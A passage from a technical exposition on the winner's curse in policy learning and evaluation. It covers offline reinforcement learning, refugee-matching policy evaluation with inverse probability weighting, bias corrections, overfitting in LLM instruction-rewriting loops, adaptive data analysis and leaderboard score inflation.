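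This extra error dominates when the target accuracy is moderate. With 1,000 states, 20 steps, d_m = 1/10,000 and ε = 1, evaluating all policies takes about four billion episodes, while the guarantee for near-optimal policies takes about 570 million, so the reduction is a factor of 7 instead of 1,000. The full reduction appears only when ε is below about 0.007.

### The case against pessimism as the only choice

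*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard view that optimism is counterproductive when the learner cannot collect new data. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) show that worst-case regret alone does not justify this view. They consider every rule that adds α/√n to the average reward of an action with n samples, then picks the action with the highest total. The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, optimistic if α is positive, and picks the highest average if α = 0. If the sample counts are fixed and α is not too far from zero, all these rules have a worst-case regret of about 1/√(n_min), up to logarithmic factors, where n_min is the smallest count. No rule can do better, because the action with the fewest samples might be the best one.

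The six-action example shows how this can happen. In the second row below, the action with 1,000 trials succeeds only 40% of the time, and nothing else changes.

| Success rate of the well-tested action | Regret of the highest average | Regret of pessimism | Regret of optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.097 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0 |

In both cases, the pessimistic analyst picks the well-tested action and the optimistic analyst does not. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can be close to the best possible on every problem. Any rule that is optimal for one problem has arbitrarily larger regret than necessary on another.

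They offer two arguments for pessimism. The first is that it succeeds under weaker conditions, since it needs plenty of data on at least one good action, while optimism needs plenty of data on every action worse than some good one. Suppose that m of k actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one sample each. Xiao and colleagues' regret bound is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k−m)!/k!. With six actions, this minimum is 83% if one has unlimited data and 95% if three do. With two actions, one of which has unlimited data, it is 50%. In practice, people who generate the data often favour actions that work, which should help pessimism further.

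Their second argument uses a different standard, which compares regret on each problem with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value there. In the first row of the table, the best action has 1,000 trials, so regret must be low to meet this standard. In the second, every best action has a single trial, so high regret counts for less. Pessimism is close to optimal by this standard, but picking the highest average is not. A limit on C* has a similar effect because it excludes problems in which the best action has hardly any data. Pessimism can therefore have a much better guarantee under a coverage condition, even though all three rules have the same worst case without one.

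Whether to be pessimistic also depends on what the analyst wants to guarantee. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* illustrates this with two actions whose confidence intervals have the same midpoint. For example, one action's value might lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8. A pessimistic analyst picks the first, which guarantees a value of at least 0.5. But regret could be as high as 0.3 with either action, and tossing a coin between them limits average regret to 0.15. The coin toss guarantees an average value of only 0.45, so it suits an analyst who wants to limit regret but not one who needs the highest guaranteed value.

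## Reporting the benefit of a learned treatment policy

An organisation that learns a policy from past records usually wants to know how much it would gain by adopting that policy. A hospital, for example, may know which drug each patient received and how the patient fared. A new policy would give some of these patients a different drug, and nobody observed how they would have fared on it. A held-out sample can therefore show how well a model predicts outcomes under past decisions, but it does not directly show the gain from a new policy.

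Analysts usually fit a model Q̂(x, t) that predicts the outcome for a person with characteristics x under treatment t, then choose the policy with the best predicted outcomes. They report the model's predicted improvement over the existing policy as the benefit. This practice is called model-based evaluation.

Bastani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the use of model-based evaluation in *Management Science*, a leading journal on quantitative decision-making. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 875 papers from 2015 to 2024, then read the 111 that looked relevant. In 55 of these, researchers had estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported the resulting gain. All but two used model-based evaluation, and 35 evaluated the policy with the same model they had used to optimise it.

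Of the 53 model-based papers, 25 defended the result by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by citing its stability, for instance across resampled data. Nine gave confidence intervals for the gain, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation. Only five papers tried to correct for the winner's curse. The survey shows how many reported gains could be inflated but does not establish the actual number.

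### A simulation in which no policy can help

Bastani and colleagues used refugee resettlement to measure the possible inflation. Agencies in the United States assign many arriving refugees to one of dozens of locations, each with limited capacity. Kirk Bansak and colleagues, in a 2018 paper in *Science*, and Narges Ahani and colleagues, in a 2021 paper, proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in every location and choosing the assignment with the highest predicted total. Both groups used model-based evaluation, and the gains in employment they reported ranged from 22% to 75%.

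The simulation copies the published distributions of refugees' characteristics and of assignments to 43 locations. A refugee with characteristics x in location t finds work with probability

½f_X(x) + ½f_L(t),

where f_X depends only on the refugee and f_L only on the location. Some refugees are more employable and some locations have more jobs, but no refugee suits one location better than another does. When every location is full, the expected number of jobs is half the sum of f_X over all refugees plus half the sum of f_L over all places. Neither sum depends on who goes where, so every assignment is equally good.

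An optimiser can still find an apparent improvement. Suppose there are two refugees and two locations with one place each, and both possible assignments give 0.6 jobs on average. If each of the four predicted probabilities is off by +0.1 or −0.1, independently and with equal chance, the higher of the two predicted totals is 0.675 on average, so the analyst would report a 12.5% gain where none exists.

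In each of 250 runs, Bastani and colleagues assigned 1,000 new refugees using models trained on 33,000 earlier ones. They tried three types of model: a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients (LASSO), a set of random forests, and a set of gradient-boosted trees, the type used in the 2018 paper. All three were well calibrated and fairly accurate on test data. Even so, the estimated gains were around 60% with the 2018 paper's method, which would be about 20 percentage points at the real test group's 34% employment rate. The estimated gains with the other two models were smaller but equally spurious.

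Ahani's team had checked its result by retraining the model on resampled training data and evaluating the same assignment with each new model. In the simulation, this check reduced the false gain for the boosted trees but left it large, and slightly increased it for LASSO. It removed most of the bias for the random forests, but in other versions of the simulation it left sizable errors in both directions. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the three model types on these results, because the order changes with the settings.

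The simulation shows that the method would report a large gain whether or not one existed. The published figures are therefore weak evidence by themselves, though the published assignments could still be effective.

### Using only the outcomes that happened

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses the people who received the treatment the new policy would have given them, and weights them to stand for everyone else. It doesn't need to predict unobserved outcomes. For example, if doctors gave a drug to a random fifth of 1,000 patients, each treated patient counts five times. If 120 of those 200 recovered, the estimated recovery rate for treating everyone is 5 × 120/1,000, or 60%.

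In general, let π₀(t | x) be the probability that the existing policy gave treatment t to a person with characteristics x, and π̂(t | x) the same probability under the learned policy. For N people in a test sample with characteristics X_n, treatments T_n and outcomes Y_n, the estimate is

V̂_IPW = (1/N) Σ_n [π̂(T_n | X_n)/π₀(T_n | X_n)] Y_n.

Suppose the analyst learned π̂ without using the treatments and outcomes in the test sample. Given π̂ and x, a test person still receives treatment t with probability π₀(t | x), and the average outcome is still the true average Q(x, t). The mean of that person's term is therefore

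Σ_t π₀(t | x) × [π̂(t | x)/π₀(t | x)] × Q(x, t) = Σ_t π̂(t | x)Q(x, t),

which is the learned policy's true value for that person. The existing probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased however badly the analyst chose π̂. The proof requires π₀ to be positive wherever π̂ is. It would fail if the same outcomes had helped to select π̂.

However, the analyst may use the test sample's characteristics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) prove that IPW remains unbiased when the policy depends on both those characteristics and the training data. This matters when assigning refugees, because respecting capacities requires considering all the new arrivals together.

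The doubly robust form, also called augmented IPW, starts from the model's prediction and uses the observed outcomes to correct it:

V̂_DR = (1/N) Σ_n {Σ_t π̂(t | X_n)Q̂(X_n, t) + [π̂(T_n | X_n)/π₀(T_n | X_n)] × [Y_n − Q̂(X_n, T_n)]}.

By the same cancellation, the correction has mean Σ_t π̂(t | x)[Q(x, t) − Q̂(x, t)]. Adding it to the prediction leaves Σ_t π̂(t | x)Q(x, t), so any error in Q̂ disappears on average, as long as Q̂ also comes from other data. Q̂ makes the estimate less noisy if it is accurate and noisier if it is poor, but doesn't bias it in either case. The estimator is called doubly robust because, when the analyst has to estimate π₀, it approaches the truth in large samples if either the outcome model or the estimate of π₀ is correct.

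The drawback of both methods is their variance. With 43 locations, 1,000 test refugees, capacities in line with past assignments and a 34% chance of employment everywhere, the variance of the IPW estimate is about 43 × 0.34/1,000. This gives a standard error of 12 percentage points, more than a third of the employment rate. The doubly robust estimate would still have a standard error of about 10 points even with a perfect model of outcomes. Reducing the IPW standard error to 2 points would require about 36,000 test refugees.

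Bastani and colleagues therefore consider medium-sized datasets the most dangerous. About 30,000 records are enough to train a model that looks accurate and stable, but an unbiased check is still too noisy to reveal its errors.

### The published gains re-examined

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the teams behind the two refugee papers before posting it. In response, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated the American gains with IPW and doubly robust methods. It first used the 2018 paper's data and models, then new models on a second dataset of all 2016 arrivals. The table gives gains in percentage points over observed employment rates of about 34%, with 95% intervals in parentheses. "Pooled" means that the algorithm treats all locations with under 1% of past assignments as one location and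 randomly distributes the refugees it sends there.

| Data | Model-based | IPW | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 paper | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 paper, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2016 arrivals | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| 2016 arrivals, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The model-based figures are not consistently higher than the others, and the gain is statistically significant in most of the variants they tried. But the intervals are wide. The doubly robust interval in the first row includes both zero and gains well above the model's 13.2 points, so an overstatement of several points would be hard to detect. The estimates also assume that past assignments were as good as random given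 the recorded characteristics, an assumption the team bases on checks of the data and conversations with the agency.

They suggest their models may have underestimated the differences between locations. Boosted trees and similar methods pull predictions towards the average, which could offset the upward bias from selection. Their newer models are Bayesian, so the argument about posterior means from the section on noisy estimates applies if the prior is reasonable.

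A randomised trial gives more direct evidence, though from Switzerland. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 refugee cases, each a family or an individual, placed between 2020 and 2023. Officials received the algorithm's recommended canton for a random half of the cases and a randomly drawn canton for the rest. Both halves had the same quotas, so the algorithm could not gain by sending more people to cantons with more jobs. Neither the officials nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation a case had received.

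Over three years, refugees in the control group worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33). The 2018 paper had predicted from Swiss records that employment in the third year would rise by 11 points, from 15% to 26%. The closest measure in the trial, employment in the 36th month, rose by 4.6 points, less than half the prediction.

The two policies differed, so the shortfall does not measure the winner's curse. The 2018 calculation had no quotas by nationality and placed a whole year's arrivals at once, while the trial placed cases one by one and used fewer characteristics. A fairer comparison uses the predictions for the policy that officials actually followed. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the trial's estimate was 3.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.7. For 2020 and 2021, the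 models predicted a gain, but the trial detected none. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which changed the labour market after the models had been trained on earlier data.

### When splitting the sample is not enough

Model-based evaluation can use sample splitting, with one model to choose the policy and another, trained on separate data, to evaluate it. This makes the evaluation errors independent of the choice of policy, but it does not remove the bias if their mean is not zero, as happens when a model is wrong in the same way on every split.

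Bastani and colleagues (2026) show this with a treatment whose dose t can be anything from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to y_max at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. Past doses were uniformly random, outcomes have no noise, and the dataset is unlimited. The analyst fits a line through the origin, βt. Least squares gives

β̂ = E[t × outcome]/E[t²] = [(1+t₀)y_max/6]/(1/3) = (1+t₀)y_max/2.

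The fitted line increases with dose throughout, so the analyst chooses t = 1 and predicts an outcome of (1+t₀)y_max/2. The true outcome is 0, so the whole prediction is bias. The mean squared prediction error over past doses is much smaller, at ε(4−ε)y_max²/12, where ε = 1 − t₀. In the table, y_max = 1.

| Best dose t₀ | Mean squared prediction error | Overstatement of the chosen dose |
|---|---|---|
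| 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.0033 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.00033 | 0.9995 |

As t₀ approaches 1, the model becomes almost perfectly accurate on average, but the overstatement approaches the largest possible outcome. The large errors are between t₀ and 1, where there are few past doses, and the optimiser chooses a dose in that range. With unlimited data, every split gives the same line, so a second model has the same errors as the first. Random doses give an average outcome of 0.5 whatever t₀ is, so with t₀ = 0.99 the analyst would report that the new policy almost doubles the average outcome, when it actually reduces it to zero.

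IPW would reveal the error if the policy drew doses at random from 0.99 to 1, a range that past data do cover. The line predicts an average outcome of 0.99 for this policy, but the true average is 0.5, the same as before. About 100 of 10,000 past records would fall in this range, and the IPW estimate would be 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.06.

A sudden drop from the best outcome to the worst is unrealistic for a single dose. Bastani and colleagues argue that similar errors arise more easily when people differ in many characteristics, because some combinations of person and treatment are always rare.

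A model flexible enough to contain the truth can have the same problem if it is regularised, meaning penalised for large coefficients. In their second example, a person's outcome is bx plus noise in either of two locations, A and B, so nobody gains by moving. Almost everyone in the data went to B. The model has one coefficient for x and another for an extra effect of x in B. The true coefficients are b and 0, but b/2 and b/2 fit the data from B equally well. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which is b² for the true pair and b²/2 for the equal pair, so its estimates are close to the equal pair.

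The predictions for B are then right, but those for A are half the correct size. With b = 10, a person with x = −1 would have an outcome of −10 in either location, but the model predicts −5 in A. The learned policy therefore sends everyone with a negative x to A. If x has a standard normal distribution, the reported gain averages about 0.2b, but the true gain is 0. Separate samples give nearly the same coefficients, so neither splitting nor resampling the data reveals the error. In the proof, the share of people sent to A shrinks as the dataset grows. If that share stayed fixed, enough data would remove the bias.

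This example is relevant to the suggestion that regularisation made the refugee estimates cautious. Pulling predictions towards an average can hide real differences between locations, but here it creates a difference that does not exist. The direction of the bias depends on what the penalty shrinks and where the data are sparse.

### Corrections that use the whole sample

Other corrections avoid losing data to splitting. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) condition on which option won. The winner's estimate must exceed the runner-up's, so given the runner-up's estimate, it follows a normal distribution truncated below at that value. The corrected value is the true mean that would make the observed estimate the median of this truncated distribution. It is equally likely to be too high or too low.

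Suppose two options have independent errors of standard deviation 1, and the winner's estimate is 2. If the runner-up's estimate is 0, the corrected value is 1.97, which is almost no correction. The corrected value falls to 1.69 if the runner-up's estimate is 1, and to about −4.8 if that estimate is 1.9. A win this narrow gives very little information about the winner's true mean, and confidence intervals can become infinitely long.

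Their hybrid method prevents such results by first computing an interval wide enough to cover all the options at once, then allowing only corrected values inside it. With Berman and colleagues' settings, the corrected value in this example could not fall below about −1.0. In their simulations, the hybrid intervals were often wider than necessary, but with yes-or-no outcomes and small samples, they contained the true value less often than intended.

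Bootstrap corrections estimate the bias by drawing many new samples from the original data. In each sample, the analyst picks a winner and measures how far its new estimate exceeds the same option's average in the original data. The analyst then subtracts the mean excess from the reported value. The standard version fails when options are equally good, because it treats the chance gap between them in the original sample as real. Modified versions handle ties but need a tuning parameter, and choosing it poorly can cause the overcorrection that Berman and colleagues found in some resampling methods.

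Other methods calculate the bias from how estimation errors affect the optimiser's choice. These methods use the full sample but require a separate derivation for each optimisation method.

All these corrections assume that the outcome estimates would be unbiased without selection. This holds in a trial that compares a few treatments and then gives everyone the one that performed best, because each estimate is a simple average. A policy that targets treatments by personal characteristics usually depends on a predictive model, whose estimates are generally biased even without selection.

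| Method | Needs unbiased outcome estimates? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model on split data | Yes | Less data for each step |
| Conditional or hybrid inference | Yes | Long intervals near ties |
| Bootstrap correction | Yes | Tuning and computing time |
| Calculated bias correction | Yes | A new derivation for each optimiser |
| IPW or doubly robust on held-out outcomes | No, if assignment probabilities are known | High variance |

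### Choosing a policy whose gain can be shown

The variance in the last row depends partly on the policy. IPW gives large weights to people whom the learned policy treats very differently from the existing one, so an analyst can make the evaluation more precise by choosing a policy closer to the existing one. Bastani and colleagues (2025) propose inference-aware policy optimisation, which chooses a policy based on both its expected gain and its expected z-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error of its IPW estimate. A z-score above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

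For a single treatment, they derive the policies with the best trade-offs. Let τ_n be the effect of treatment on person n and η_n the variance of its IPW estimate. Starting from the existing policy, each person's probability of treatment moves in the direction of the better option, at a speed proportional to τ_n/η_n, until it reaches 0 or 1. The z-score is highest when the first person reaches that limit, where it equals

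√(Σ_n τ_n²/η_n).

Moving further raises the expected gain but lowers the z-score.

Suppose a trial treated a random half of 200 people, and treatment raises everyone's average outcome from −0.2 to +0.2. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 for 100 of the 200 people and 10 for the other 100.

| Policy | Expected gain per person | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.20 | 0.40 |
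| Highest z-score | 0.10 | 2.01 |

The policy with the highest z-score treats everyone in the first group and leaves the second group's probability almost unchanged, at 50.5%. It gives up half the expected gain for about an even chance of a significant result. Treating everyone would be better for the people concerned, but the trial could hardly ever show this. If the trial had included only the first group, the z-score for treating everyone would have been 2.0, so adding 100 people with noisy outcomes weakened the evidence.

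Most of these policies are partly random, so two people with identical characteristics may receive different treatments. The analyst must estimate the effects and variances from training data, so the chosen policy will fall short of the best trade-off. Estimation errors do not bias the evaluation, because IPW is unbiased for any policy fixed before the analyst looks at the test outcomes. Bastani and colleagues therefore advise choosing a single policy in advance. Evaluating several policies on the same outcomes and reporting the best would reintroduce the winner's curse.

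## Language models tuned and ranked on a reused test set

Some systems have a language model repeatedly rewrite its own instruction. They score each rewrite on the same small set of test questions and keep it if it scores better than the current instruction. An instruction is a policy because it determines how the model answers every question it might receive. Its true value is the share of all those questions that the model would answer correctly, and its estimated value is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. The final instruction is a learned policy selected by its test score, so that score is subject to the winner's curse.

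### A loop that keeps whatever scores higher

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, by Hu and Tang, measures this effect for small Qwen language models. In each round, the model sees its current instruction, a task description and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. A greedy rule adopts the highest-scoring version if it beats the current instruction. The scores come from a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which stays the same for all 20 rounds. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran four combinations of model and task eight times each.

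With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score on the selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the Banking77 runs with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The small set sometimes led to worse choices as well as inflated scores. On TREC, the smaller of two models gained 13.7 points of held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions and 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, the size of the set made no clear difference, because no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points.

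Hu and Tang found similar overstatement in GEPA, a published tool that searches for better instructions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own scores implied gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the held-out gains were 19.2 and 1.2. When they restarted GEPA from one of its best earlier results, its scores implied a further 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. Yet using more validation questions did not clearly improve GEPA's instructions. For the same number of evaluations, GEPA could try about ten times as many candidates with the smaller set, which may have made up for the noisier scores.

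### The size of the overstatement

Suppose the true effects of the K rewrites in a round have a standard deviation of s, and the errors that differ between rewrites have a standard deviation of e. Let κ be the average of the highest of K standard normal variables, which is 1.03 for four rewrites. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), so the highest exceeds the round's average by κ√(s² + e²). Only the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real, as in the formula for shrinkage. The rest is error, so the best-scoring rewrite's gain is overstated on average by

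κe²/√(s² + e²).

For four rewrites, take s = 7 points and suppose e is 5.6 points with 16 questions, which is typical of Hu and Tang's data. The overstatement is then 3.6 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.3. Using 16 times as many questions reduces e by a factor of 4 but the overstatement by a factor of about 13, because real differences between the rewrites now largely determine which one wins.

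Errors in the current instruction's score shift all four measured gains by the same amount and average to zero on fresh questions, so they do not appear in the formula.

The formula describes the best-scoring rewrite before the loop decides whether to adopt it. That decision is a second selection, which matters because most rewrites are harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helps, but in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. If a rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current instruction, and measurement error is normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, the rewrite appears better 16% of the time. In those cases its measured gain averages 2.6 points, which overstates its true effect by 7.6 points.

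After allowing for this second selection, Hu and Tang compared the model's predictions with 72 adoptions in the first round. With 16 questions, the model predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed overstatement was 9.1. The two agree only on average. For Banking77 alone, the model predicted 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9, based on just a few adoptions.

### Lucky scores and stricter rules

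In later rounds, the current instruction was itself chosen for its score on the same questions, so that score is probably too high. The error in a rewrite's measured gain is the error in the rewrite's score minus the error in the current instruction's score, so overestimating the current instruction's score lowers the measured gain and makes that instruction harder to beat.

For example, suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60%, but the model answered 12 of the 16 selection questions correctly with it, or 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% has to score at least 13 to replace it. If the rewrite's errors are independent of the current instruction's, this happens only 25% of the time. If both were scored on 16 new questions, the rewrite would win about two thirds of the time.

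Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and their data are consistent with it. With 16 questions, the scores of rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh questions. However, the rewrites may share some of the current instruction's luck, and the experiment did not isolate the cause. Drawing new questions every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

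They also tested three stricter rules for adopting a rewrite:

- A significance test, which requires the improvement to be significant at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm, which picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule, which shrinks the measured gains using a prior from pilot runs and adopts a rewrite only if its estimated gain is still positive.

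None of these rules beat the greedy rule over whole runs. With 16 questions, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy and the Bayesian rule 2.1 points below, differences that could be due to chance. On TREC, the significance test ended 7.4 points below greedy for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger. With so few questions, the test can reject even a large improvement. A rewrite that corrects four answers and spoils none scores 25 points higher, but the probability of four such wins by luck is 1/16, so it fails at the 5% level.

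The calibrated rules improved single decisions on fresh questions, mainly by adopting fewer rewrites. Lock-in may already cause the greedy loop to adopt fewer rewrites in later rounds, leaving fewer mistakes for a stricter rule to prevent.

Another remedy takes fewer evaluations and corrects the reported gain without changing which instruction the loop selects. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This adds 128 evaluations to the 1,280 that a loop with 16 questions needs for its rewrites. The rescoring removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred questions.

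### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The bias from choosing among K fixed options grows only with √(ln K). That result does not apply when later rewrites depend on which earlier ones scored best, because the options then depend on the test set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a single adaptive step causes a much larger error.

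An analyst has n records, each with d attributes. All attributes are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst first asks for the sample average of each attribute. The last question is about a weighted sum in which each attribute has weight +1/√d if its sample average was positive and −1/√d if it was negative. The true mean of this sum is 0 whatever the weights are. In the sample, however, every attribute now contributes a positive amount, and the average answer is

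(1/√d) × d × √(2/(πn)) = √(2d/(πn)).

With 10,000 records and 10,000 attributes, the error in the last answer is 0.80. If the analyst had fixed all 10,001 questions in advance, the largest error in any answer would be about 0.04. The last question uses only the sign of each earlier answer, but it combines 10,000 small errors so that they add up rather than cancel.

The number of records needed to answer m questions to a given accuracy grows with log m if the questions are fixed in advance. If the analyst instead chooses each question after seeing earlier answers, and those answers are plain sample averages, the number grows in proportion to m in the worst case, as it would if the analyst collected fresh records for every question.

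Dwork and colleagues show that adding random noise to the answers computed from a reused test set reduces overfitting to it. Their argument uses differential privacy, which requires that replacing one record change the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of e^ε. If an analyst sees only such answers, their choice of questions cannot depend strongly on any single record.

Let φ be the chosen question, with values between 0 and 1, let xᵢ be a record in the dataset and let x be a fresh one. If someone replaced xᵢ in the dataset before the analysis, φ would be independent of xᵢ, and φ(xᵢ) would have the same average as φ(x). Privacy limits how much this replacement can matter, so

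E[φ(xᵢ)] ≤ e^ε E[φ(x)].

The sample average is therefore too high by at most e^ε − 1 in expectation, or about 0.05 for ε = 0.05. The proof resembles leave-one-out analysis, except that the added noise guarantees that the learned object and its near-copy are close. Dwork and colleagues prove a stronger version that holds with high probability, so it can cover many questions at once.

The next table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and treats the required accuracy as fixed.

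| How the analyst gets answers | Adaptive questions that n records support |
|---|---|
| Plain sample averages | n |
| Averages with independent noise | n² |
| Jointly computed noisy answers | Exponentially many in n |

With 10,000 records, the first two rows give 10,000 and 100 million questions. The third method is impractical because its computing time grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Other researchers have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer many more than n² arbitrary adaptive questions.

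### A holdout set that analysts can reuse

The problem is easier for an analyst who also has a training set, because they then need the holdout set only to detect overfitting. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this fact in an algorithm called Thresholdout, which computes the average for each question on both the training set and the holdout set.

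1. If the two averages differ by less than a noisy threshold, Thresholdout returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget B.
3. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Only detected overfitting uses up the budget B, because agreement reveals very little about the holdout set. The number of questions can therefore be exponential in n, as long as B is below about n².

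One test of Thresholdout used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the reported accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. With Thresholdout, whose threshold was 4 percentage points, the reported accuracy stayed within that distance of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did help predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

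These experiments used much less noise than the proof requires. The proof's constants require about 69 million holdout records to answer 1,000 adaptive questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,100 records for 1,000 questions fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the constants for direct use.

### Returning only a yes or no

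A self-improvement loop could also limit what its proposer learns from the test set. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a method, REUSE, that tells the proposer only which candidate was adopted, if any. For any fixed history of these decisions, the next candidates do not depend on the test set, so an ordinary significance test is valid. A union bound over all possible histories then covers the one that occurs, much as the proof for online learning covers all possible histories of visits.

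With K candidates per round and p adoptions before round t, there are C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with an adoption. With eight candidates per round and five adoptions before round 200, there are about 8 × 10¹³ histories, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 32.

Sun and colleagues tested the method in loops where a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest. Each loop ran for 200 rounds with 2,000 test examples. They counted the adoption of a change as false if the change did not improve accuracy on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

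| Rule | Adoptions per run | False adoptions in 30 runs | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Equal error budget for every test | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE gives early rounds more of the allowed error probability, which helps because early changes tend to bring the largest gains. With a total error level of 5%, each candidate in the first round gets 0.0016, compared with 0.00003 if the total were split equally among all 1,600 possible tests.

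The equal-budget rule, which ignores adaptive dependence, also made no false adoptions, so the experiment does not show how many of the greedy rule's errors came from adaptation and how many from ordinary selection and repeated testing. REUSE did not improve on the greedy rule's final accuracy, which agrees with Hu and Tang's result, but it made nearly the same progress and produced a list of changes that can be trusted.

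### Leaderboards

A public leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same tasks, so the winner's curse inflates the top score even when nobody tunes a model on the test set. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They use a February 2026 snapshot of the official leaderboard with 173 entries. The two entries tied for first each solved 79.2% of the tasks, and correcting for the winner's curse lowers this to 78.3%.

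Xu and colleagues modify a bootstrap correction to handle near-ties. For each new sample, they draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, which makes the sample's noise large compared with the chance gaps between the models' scores. For SWE-bench Verified, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and rank all models on them.
2. Record how far the winner's score on these tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark.
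3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the results and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because the full benchmark is less noisy than the smaller samples.

A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. If 13 equally good models had independent errors of that size, the best score would be about 3 points too high. The estimated bias of 0.9 points is smaller, probably because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks and are not all equally good.

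The samples also show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders each ranked first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed model in 26%. Xu and colleagues give each model an interval containing at least 80% of its ranks, and group models whose intervals overlap. This puts 13 models in the leading group, or 29 if the intervals contain 99% of the ranks. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, including seven times by less than 0.9 points.

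Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. When models were ranked on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored on the other half, the correction reduced the average size of the top model's bias from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In a simulation with known true scores, the correction removed most of the bias, but the typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points because the sampling noise in each leaderboard remained.

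### Variants that never appear on the leaderboard

This correction covers selection among the models a leaderboard displays, but a developer may have tested many others privately and submitted the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete in pairs, and released the best one.

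Outsiders usually do not know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead statistically insignificant. Without selection, a lead is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test if it exceeds 1.64 standard errors. A union bound over 27 variants raises this threshold to 2.90. The necessary lead is smaller if the variants' scores are correlated, since near-identical models offer few chances for a lucky score.

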